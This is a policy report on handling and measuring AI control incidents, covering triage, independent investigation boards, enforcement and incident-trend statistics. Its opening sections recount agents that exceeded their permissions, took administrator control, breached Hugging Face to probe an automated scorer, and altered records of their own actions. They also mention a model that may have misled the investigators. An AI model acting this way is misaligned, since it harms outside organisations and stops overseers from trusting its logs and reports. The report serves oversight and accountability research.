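Triage means ranking reports by urgency before anyone knows all the facts. NIST recommends that organisations agree on severity scores for control incidents in advance, but it lists the scores as future work. It is also unclear who should act on a score. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as still to be clarified. Until a common scale exists, an official can rank reports by three facts that a first notice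 should contain: whether the agent is still active, whether it has reached another organisation, and whether that organisation knows.

OpenAI's handling of its own alerts shows how triage can fail. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared system and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared system. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

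The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Anyone who had read the three warnings together would have had good reason to keep the tests switched off. A regulator could likewise miss the significance of reports that look minor one at a time, so it should link reports about the same model and rank them again whenever a new one arrives.

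OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This will interrupt some harmless experiments, but under the old practice the evaluation continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it.

### Preserving the evidence

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials in files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

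However, containment can make evidence inaccessible. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so outside investigators could not run it. The October federal practices recommend keeping model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A law could go further and require a sealed copy of the model that investigators may run in isolation.

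The records may be unreliable. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the alterations they found were small tests. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, by which time agents had enough control that they could have deleted messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the copy, but they could not rule it out.

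### Two inquiries into one breach

OpenAI investigated with outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| What they examined | Events from April to July, the models' training, the company's response and its planned fixes | The agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration, almost entirely from 7 to 13 July |
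| Access | Its own systems, staff and training records | Six days on the premises; about 1,300 transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files; conversations with nine researchers |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Causes they identified | Tasks that could not be solved, persistence, messages from other agents, and training that had rewarded similar conduct | Tasks that could not be solved, a search for ways to fool the automated scorer, and a readiness to help other agents |
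| What they left open | Why staff did not escalate the early warnings, which OpenAI is still reviewing | How the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate |

Both teams blamed unsolvable tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. That is strong evidence of a link, but agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, and the extra time might explain the link. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer used the board more. To separate the two explanations, an investigator could give agents solvable tasks and make them work for just as long.

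The teams described the agents' motive differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The difference matters for prevention because keeping the answers off outside websites would not have removed the motive that Wijk and colleagues found. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

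OpenAI reported that models had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting round the limits of a task, and that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. This is its most important finding for preventing a repeat. METR and Redwood could not test this claim, because training was outside their remit, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose.

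Their own findings have limits too. The three investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators who need a company's invitation will always face pressure not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and these three acknowledged that it had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

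### How accident investigation boards work

Aviation law removes much of this pressure. The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft may send representatives. The lead country should send a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish the final one within a year.

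In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate. It takes custody of wreckage and flight recorders and can compel companies to hand over evidence. Under its party system, it invites the airline, the manufacturer and others with technical knowledge to help gather facts, but bars their lawyers and insurers. The parties may suggest conclusions, but only the board determines the probable cause. The board can also expel a party, as it did in 2018 when it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash after the company published information about the crash without the board's approval.

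American law forbids the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which reduces but does not remove companies' reasons to withhold information. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), the research organisation RAND warned that parties facing large lawsuits have an interest in steering an inquiry, and advised the board to draw on more independent experts.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Department of Transportation must reply to a recommendation within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses, and the board publishes whether it considers each response acceptable. Because the board doesn't write the safety rules, it is free to criticise them. The weakness is that its recommendations can take decades to be carried out. Around 1970 the board began recommending systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Congress made them compulsory on many lines only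 in 2008, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

### Applying the model to AI

AI investigators depend on the developer for evidence, because it holds the model, the logs and the training data, and employs the people who understand them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR's researchers had the transcripts and spoke with staff. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and they had no access to training data.

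A party system would suit this problem because the developer's engineers would help interpret the evidence, while the investigators would set the questions and write the conclusions. But the investigators would also need a legal right of access. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* made the same point, asking legislators to consider requiring NTSB-level access for incidents above a fixed level of severity.

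An AI incident may also not recur when investigators repeat the conditions, because a model can act differently each time. Air crash investigators also have to work without repeating the crash, and AI investigators can at least run the model many times and measure how often it misbehaves. OpenAI did this after the breach and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and surrounding software of the public product.

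Investigators need many runs to reproduce rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, an investigator who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Incidents that arise from hundreds of agents interacting are even harder to reproduce, because each attempt means running all of the agents together.

### Who should investigate

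In 2024, CSET proposed an independent agency that would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements, citing the transport boards as its precedent. GovAI would require independent investigations of serious near misses as well as incidents. This matters a great deal in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI discovered the agents' control of its internal system on 5 July, six days before they broke into Hugging Face. If a near-miss rule had covered that discovery, an outside investigator could have started an inquiry and asked about the message board while there was still time to stop the tests, even though no inquiry would have finished in six days.

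Ortega goes further than either, proposing an agency that could investigate a cause and then order every relevant AI provider to improve its security. That would be faster than waiting for a regulator to adopt a recommendation, but the agency would later have to investigate failures of its own orders. A cheaper option is to build the capacity inside an existing ministry, as Shaffer Shane proposed for the British technology department.

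The alternative is to leave inquiries to developers and have regulators review the results. The October federal practices take this approach and call for a root-cause analysis and an after-action report from the developer, as Hoefer describes. Developers know their own systems and can start at once, and OpenAI did publish embarrassing facts, including the advice not to stop the June evaluation. But a regulator who sees only the finished report can't tell what the company left out or chose not to examine.

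Independent inquiries need not be very expensive. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI took 18 person-days on site and about $400,000 of computing. Ten such inquiries a year would take 180 person-days on site and $4 million of computing, compared with the $10.4 million that New York has budgeted for its whole scheme. Writing the reports and any search of training data would add to this, but the total would still be far below the cost of the NTSB, which has about 400 staff and spends roughly $140 million a year.

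Qualified investigators are harder to find than funding, because most people who can analyse a frontier model's behaviour work for developers or for groups that depend on developers' cooperation. A new investigative body could keep a small permanent staff and borrow specialists for each case, excluding anyone with a recent stake in the company under investigation or its competitors.

Speed is the best argument for letting the developer investigate. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the first pedestrian death caused by an automated car, and a frontier developer may replace its models several times in that period. METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing their terms, but only by leaving out the hardest questions. METR suggests a narrower first investigation to establish basic facts quickly. An authority could publish an independent factual report after about 30 days, as under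 Annex 13, and the full analysis of causes later.

For most reports, an inquiry by the developer, with spot checks, should be enough. The case for an outside investigator is strongest when agents reach another organisation's systems or when the developer has lost control of the agents. The authority, not the developer, should decide which cases need an outside investigator.

### Checking the fixes and spreading the lessons

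OpenAI published a plan to improve containment, monitoring, training and incident response. Its internal safety group and a board committee review this work, which METR and Redwood's terms excluded. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. An outside investigator could check this by running the monitor on the stored transcripts. The test would be fairer if it also included incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen, because they already knew what the July agents had done.

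GovAI proposes requiring developers to make such plans and having somebody follow them up. The NTSB's tracking of recommendations is an obvious template for the follow-up. For each fix, the authority would record who is responsible, when it is due and what evidence would show that it works. It would close the entry only after seeing that evidence.

Lessons about software can already reach the people who need them. On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of the compromised program about the flaw its agents had exploited, so the maker could repair it for other customers. There is no comparable legal route for sharing lessons about a model's behaviour. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also reportedly set up improvised message boards, so a short notice in June might have helped several developers. GovAI points out that even the EU's rules do not require developers to share such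 lessons routinely.

### What a report can set off under present law

| Law or guidance | Demand more information | Fine the company | Order a fix or restrict the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No special power | Yes, through a lawsuit by the attorney general against a large developer | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, and the Commission can evaluate the model | Yes | Yes, including withdrawal from the market |
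| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, once the rules apply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October federal practices | No | No | No |
| US road safety law, for automated cars | Yes | Yes | Yes, including recalls |

A California developer can be fined for failing to report an incident, making a false statement or breaching its own published safety framework, but not for the incident itself. If the developer reports on time and has followed its framework, the emergency office can do little more than record the report.

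The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so it could commission an inquiry like METR and Redwood's without the developer's invitation, though it is not required to. Taking a model off the market would have achieved little in the Hugging Face case, because the main model was never on the market. For high-risk systems, national authorities will have to take appropriate measures within seven days of a report.

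Formal responses to the incidents of 2026 have so far been modest. California decided that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, and Australia began to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. In October the White House's task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Press accounts of these cases mention no fine and no order restricting a model.

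On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement involving AI. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its founding memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A control incident doesn't fit that list well, because nobody told the agent to do what it did, and many crimes require intent.

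Automated driving offers a fuller example of enforcement. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its reports to the federal road safety regulator. In 2024 it agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million for the omission, and another $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report.

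## Measuring incident trends from reports

An authority that has dealt with individual reports will also want to know whether incidents are becoming more common. The number of reports it receives in a period is the product of four quantities:

- reports = exposure × true rate × share detected × share reported

The true rate is the number of incidents, including those nobody notices, per unit of exposure. For AI agents, exposure might be measured in agent-hours. The share detected is the proportion of incidents found by someone able to report them, and the share reported is the proportion of those that reach the authority.

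### How reports can rise while the rate falls

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| True rate per million hours | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Incidents | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
| Share detected | 30% | 60% | × 2 |
| Share of detected incidents reported | 50% | 80% | × 1.6 |
| Reports | 30 | 192 | × 6.4 |

In this example, reports rise 6.4-fold and incidents double, even though the number of incidents per hour of agents' work halves. A legislator deciding how much to spend on emergency response needs the total number of incidents, while an engineer who wants to know whether agents have become safer needs the hourly rate.

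Dividing reports by exposure doesn't solve the problem. The authority would calculate 3 reports per million hours in year one and 4.8 in year two, a rise of 60%, because developers found and reported 15% of incidents in the first year and 48% in the second. If officials have removed duplicates and false reports, the calculated rate is still a minimum, so the true rate in year two was at least 4.8 incidents per million hours.

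A developer could estimate the share of incidents it detects by planting artificial ones in its logs. If its monitoring catches 120 out of 200, the share is about 60%, or somewhat less if the artificial incidents are easier to spot than real ones. Audits of flagged events show what share of detected incidents the developer reports, and capture-recapture estimates the share of all incidents that are both detected and reported.

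Reports can also fall because developers are missing more incidents. If models became better at concealing what they had done and developers detected 15% of incidents in year two instead of 60%, the authority would receive 48 reports instead of 192.

### Counts in the public databases

The most widely quoted trend comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. It reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The annual figure was under 100 before 2022. In TIME, Booth (2026) cited the database's counts as a sign that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer.

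For a database of news reports, the last term of the identity is the share of incidents that a journalist covers and an editor then enters. A change in the editor's work can therefore look like a change in the number of incidents. Atherton's quarterly roundups show 101 new entries from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 in the three months after that, and 148 from May to July 2026. The final 36% rise came partly from a decision to search for older cases in Kosovo, after reports of manipulated media around its election. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurred.

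Only about a third of the first 122 entries in that batch describe incidents that happened between May and July 2026, and one concerns a scam dated to January 2020. Counting by the date of the event, rather than the date of the entry, is therefore a better way to measure the trend in incidents. Even then the totals change, because editors keep adding incidents to past years. TechRound (2026) reported 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford's count.

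According to Stanford HAI, the OECD's monitor, which gathers news automatically, recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. But the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the monitor's data, describes that share as stable. Either way, journalists' growing interest in AI could explain most of the rise in recorded incidents.

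The volume of AI news is a poor substitute for exposure, however. If newspapers publish twice as many articles about AI companies' stock prices, incidents become a smaller share of AI news even though AI is no safer. Shares of coverage can also mislead when analysts compare kinds of harm. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining attention relative to others. A theme can lose share in such an analysis while its number of incidents grows.

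What the monitor counts as a single entry also varies. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study of nearly 700 separate cases. Another combines the Hugging Face breach with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. A third, which the software classed as a hazard, contains only a bank chief executive's warning about job losses. The AI Incident Database separates incidents from reports, but readers can confuse the two. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) uses the total number of reports, which is roughly four times the number of incidents.

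A survey avoids some of these problems because every company answers the same question, whether or not a journalist has noticed anything. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%, or from 2.4% to 4% of all organisations surveyed. The results don't show incidents spreading to more companies, though the survey left out China and companies can only count incidents they detect.

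The public databases leave little doubt that people are recording more AI incidents than they did in 2022. The actual number of incidents has very probably grown too, because far more people use AI. None of these counts can show whether any given use has become more dangerous. Richards and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database's statistics as "heavily impacted by sampling bias", and MIT's *Incident Timeline*, which charts the same data, has a similar warning.

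### Misbehaviour inferred from public posts

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to measure a trend in AI misbehaviour without waiting for news reports. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or users want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of the posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

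The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month, from 12 October to 12 November 2025, and 319 in the last, from 9 February to 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold rise that chance cannot plausibly explain. Two baselines grew much more slowly. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold.

The baselines are the study's best feature because they partly control for the share of incidents that people report. If people had only become keener to post about AI misbehaviour, the baseline that rose 1.7-fold should have risen about as much as the incident count, which rose 4.9-fold. The study also used the same model to score every post, which kept the definition of an incident constant.

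Neither baseline measures exposure. If people's use of AI agents had tripled over the five months, and they had become 1.7 times as likely to post evidence when an agent misbehaved, reports would have risen 5.1-fold with no change in the agents' behaviour. Nobody outside the companies knows whether use tripled. But several of the most striking cases involved OpenClaw and other agents that can act on a user's files and accounts, and such agents were spreading quickly. An expert quoted by Common Dreams (2026) expected people to put AI to riskier uses, which would raise the number of incidents even if the models stayed the same.

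Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use or more attention to good evidence could account for the rise. The threshold also matters, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, where the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. Two human experts agreed reasonably well when they scored 52 posts (a weighted kappa of 0.70), and Claude agreed slightly better with their consensus (0.77), but a small change in how the model scored borderline posts would change the total a great deal. The columnist Bordoloi complained that the report relied more on its language than on its data. That is fair about the word "scheming", since many of the cases do not meet even the researchers' own definition of it, but the choice of words does not account for a fivefold rise.

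Posts on X also miss successful deception, which would be the most worrying behaviour. Users can only post screenshots of deception they have noticed, so the count would be lower if agents deceived people more successfully.

### Correcting for delay, definitions and chance

The count for the most recent period in any series is too low because some reports have yet to arrive. Suppose an authority has received 30 reports of incidents that took place last quarter, and that for earlier quarters, 40% of the eventual total had arrived by the same point. It should then expect about 30 / 0.40 = 75 reports in total. Epidemiologists use the same method, called nowcasting, to estimate current cases of a disease when laboratory results arrive late.

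Even if the 40% is exactly right, the estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 55 to 97. If the true figure were 30% or 50%, the expected total would be 100 or 60. The AI Incident Database has a page on the gap between each incident and its first published report, which a researcher could use to estimate a correction for the delay in news coverage. The further delay between that report and an editor creating an entry would need a separate correction.

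The method fails when the reporting delay changes. New York's 72-hour deadline will probably make reports arrive sooner from January 2027. If 80% of a quarter's reports then arrived by the time 40% used to, 30 reports would imply a total of about 38, but an official who still divided by 0.40 would estimate 75. Developers' searches of old records in autumn 2026 had a different effect, uncovering many months of incidents within a few weeks. Correcting for delay also cannot account for incidents that are never discovered.

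When the definition of a reportable incident changes, the number of reports jumps or drops in a way that looks like a change in safety. The simplest remedy is to classify reports under both definitions for a time. If 60 reports in six months meet the new definition and 40 of them would have met the old one, an analyst can multiply earlier figures by 1.5 to make them comparable. This works only if the ratio was the same in earlier years, which is doubtful when the kinds of incident are changing. Tracking a narrower class that both definitions include, such as deaths, is safer. The OECD began classifying news with new language models in November 2024 and is reclassifying older entries the same way, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Until that work is complete, a difference between the counts before and after that date may partly reflect the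 change of classifier.

Chance matters most when numbers are small, as they will be in the first state summaries. Suppose California receives 4 reports in one year and 9 in the next. If the underlying rate and exposure had stayed the same, each of the 13 reports would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then occur about 27% of the time. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of more than a third in the underlying rate to a tenfold rise. If exposure had doubled and the rate had stayed the same, about 9 of the 13 reports would be expected in the second year.

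The calculation assumes that reports are independent, but reports of AI incidents often aren't. One fault in a widely used model can cause dozens of reports in a week, so officials should run the test on the number of separate faults. They should also expect false alarms if they test many categories. If they test ten categories in which nothing has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

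Passing the test does not show what caused a rise, either. An increase as large as the one from 109 to 148 entries in the AI Incident Database would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Excluding the 15 entries from Kosovo raises that probability to about 14%, though the earlier quarters may also have had clusters like this one.

### Crash reports on automated driving

The closest precedent for a series of compulsory AI incident reports is the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021 the order has required companies to report crashes of vehicles equipped with automated driving systems, which drive by themselves, or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

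A company must report a crash if its automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash was serious enough. According to NHTSA, a crash is serious enough if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an air bag deploys, a vehicle is towed, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist (injured or not), or property damage reaches a certain amount. The 30-second window prevents companies from leaving out crashes in which the system handed control to a person just before impact. A rule for AI agents could use a similar window to cover harm that occurs shortly after an operator stops the agent.

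The agency has changed the order several times, and each change affects the counts. Under the original rules, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day and send an update within ten days. They reported all other automated-driving crashes with injury or property damage monthly (FleetOwner). The 2023 amendment changed the definition of an "engaged" system and added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

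NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and made larger changes. It extended the one-day reporting deadline to five days, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. A 2026 Federal Register notice lists the other changes. Companies now have to report minor crashes of automated driving systems only if property damage exceeds a threshold, which the order sets at $1,000. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle, update a report when they have nothing new to add, or file a monthly report when they have had no crashes.

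NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the amendment in separate files, so analysts can at least see where the reporting rules changed. They could compare 2024 with 2026 by counting only crashes with an air bag deployment, which companies had to report under both versions. Now that companies no longer file monthly nil reports, a company with no reports may have had no reportable crashes, or it may have forgotten to file.

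Duplicate reports were common under the earlier rules. A car's manufacturer, its software developer and the company operating it might each report the same crash, and NHTSA warns that totals in its charts can exceed the number of crashes. Since 2025, a second company has had to report only if it has different information. The number of reports could therefore fall even if the number of crashes stays the same.

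Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash, the software version, and whether the vehicle was operating under the conditions it was designed for. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether an update made the cars safer. AI incident reports would similarly lose much of their value if developers could withhold the model's name and version.

The largest gap in NHTSA's data is mileage, which its order does not require companies to report. In the first ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in the data. But Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than most of its rivals, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, so it also detected crashes that another manufacturer would have missed. Both differences raised Tesla's count, regardless of how dangerous its system was.

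### Mileage and a human benchmark

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filled the gap for its own cars by publishing their mileage. In a December 2023 preprint, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues combined this mileage with the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA. They found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. For police-recorded crashes, the rates were 2.1 and 4.85.

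The first of these rates is based on only three crashes. Human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.09 to 1.2. By January 2025 the cars had driven 56.7 million miles, eight times as far, so raw crash reports could have risen eightfold in those 15 months with no change in safety. In a 2025 study covering the longer distance, Kusano and colleagues estimated that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%.

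These studies have several weaknesses. Waymo's employees wrote them and supplied the mileage. Human crash rates come mainly from police records, and NHTSA has estimated that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. Researchers can adjust for this, but the results then depend heavily on the estimate, because correcting for a missing 32% raises the human injury-crash rate by 47%. Human drivers also use older cars and drive on different roads, at different times and in different weather.

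The benchmark depends heavily on what counts as a crash. In a 2023 study with the company Cruise, Flannagan and colleagues estimated about 65 crashes per million miles for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, more than 13 times the police-recorded benchmark in Waymo's study. Their estimate included minor contacts that no driver would report to the police. An analyst who compared a company's complete record of minor contacts with police data on human drivers would wrongly conclude that the automated cars were dangerous.

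Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on NHTSA's definitions or on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims against human drivers. They found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. The injury figure rests on two claims, and Waymo staff again took part in the study, but the result is close to that of the crash studies.

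Deaths are too rare for incident reports to measure their rate reliably. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was below that of American drivers. Catastrophic AI incidents are much rarer per unit of use than fatal crashes, so years without one will be only weak evidence about their probability.

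AI agents have no equivalent of the human benchmark. Nobody records how many times office workers delete the wrong files per million hours worked, although a company could measure this by assigning the same tasks to employees and agents. Until such figures exist, the most useful comparison is between a model and its predecessor on the same tasks with the same permissions.

### Accident precursors in nuclear power

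Nuclear accidents are too rare for counts to show a trend, so regulators measure how close lesser events came to becoming accidents. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators recovered in time. Eighteen months later a similar failure at Three Mile Island led to a partial meltdown. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme to find events like the one at Davis-Besse.

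NRC analysts begin with the event reports that plant operators must file. They enter what happened into a model of the plant that lists the safety systems, how each can fail, and the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core. Equipment that failed in the event counts as failed, and everything else keeps its normal probability of failure. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

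Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is out of service. The other generator fails to start 2% of the time. In 4% of those cases, the remaining pumps fail to keep the core cool until power returns.

- conditional probability of core damage: 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 8 in 10,000

An event is a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The example is a precursor, but its probability is just below the threshold for a significant one.

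The method also covers faults that caused no trouble. Suppose the same generator is broken for 30 days and the grid never fails in that time. If the plant normally loses grid power 0.03 times a year, the chance of losing it in those 30 days is about 0.0025. If both generators were available and their failures were independent, the chance of core damage after a power loss would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.000016. The broken generator raises it to 0.0008.

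- added probability of core damage: 0.0025 × (0.0008 − 0.000016) = about 0.000002, or 2 in a million

In 2002 inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. No accident resulted, but the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made it a significant precursor.

To measure a trend, the NRC counts precursors per year of reactor operation, separates them by severity, and tests whether the rate has changed over about a decade. Exposure is easy to measure because the number of running reactors is known. Scoring precursors by severity keeps many trivial faults from hiding a grave one, as they would in a plain count. Scores from different years are comparable only if the plant models stay the same, so improving the models creates the same kind of break in the trend as a new definition.

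An AI regulator could not calculate such scores today. A reactor has a fixed set of safety systems, and decades of testing show how often a pump or generator fails. Developers change an agent's model, tools and permissions every few months, and nobody has comparable failure rates for content filters, monitoring software or the staff who respond to alerts. AI incidents also have no single outcome like core damage. An agent that gets out of a test environment might delete records, steal money or do nothing.

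The safeguards may not fail independently either. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is reasonable for two generators only if the same flood would not disable both, and nuclear analysts spend much of their effort on such common causes of failure. An AI agent can look for a way past each safeguard in turn, and hundreds of copies of one model are likely to make the same choices. In the Hugging Face case, a monitor raised an alert two weeks before the breach, but staff let the evaluation continue. A calculation that treated the monitor and the staff as independent barriers would have greatly underestimated the chance of the breach.

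AI investigators have one advantage over nuclear ones because they can repeat the event. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, the share of runs in which Astra attacked targets outside its task measures the probability of one step in a possible accident. Developers could measure the later steps by replaying an incident with one safeguard switched off at a time. Until they do, officials could use a cruder measure, the number of working safeguards that remained between the agent and serious harm. If more incidents in a year had only one safeguard left, that would be a warning even if the total number of incidents had fallen.

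### Exposure measures that developers could report

No single measure suits every kind of AI incident.

| Measure | Where it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Overall comparison between years | A faster model does more in an hour |
| Actions, by type | Rates of wrongful deletions, payments or messages | Developers may divide the same work into different numbers of actions |
| Completed tasks | Comparison with human workers | Tasks vary in length and difficulty |
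| Agent-hours with live internet access or permission to change records | Incidents that affect outsiders | Developers must log each agent's permissions |
| Evaluation runs with live internet access | Incidents during testing | Some tests deliberately provoke misbehaviour |
| Share of agent-hours under monitoring | Changes in detection | Monitoring varies in quality |

Agent-hours are the best starting point because they apply to every agent, but the authority should ask for them separately by level of access. Otherwise a change in the mix of work can reverse the trend. Suppose agents work one million hours without internet access, at 1 incident per million hours, and one million hours with it, at 20 per million. The overall rate is 21 incidents in two million hours, or 10.5 per million. The next year, agents work nine million hours without access, at 2 incidents per million, and one million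 with it, at 30 per million. The overall rate falls to 4.8 per million, although the rate for each kind of work has risen.

Developers that charge customers by use already have to measure that use, and they need records of agents' actions to investigate incidents. The extra work would mostly be agreeing on definitions, such as whether an agent that waits an hour for a file to download has worked for an hour. Computing bills are a rougher check on use than on training compute, because the same bill can pay for much more work as models become more efficient. Nobody can supply the total for openly released models. Download counts do not show how many copies people use or for how long, so the authority would have to rely on surveys of the companies that run these models.

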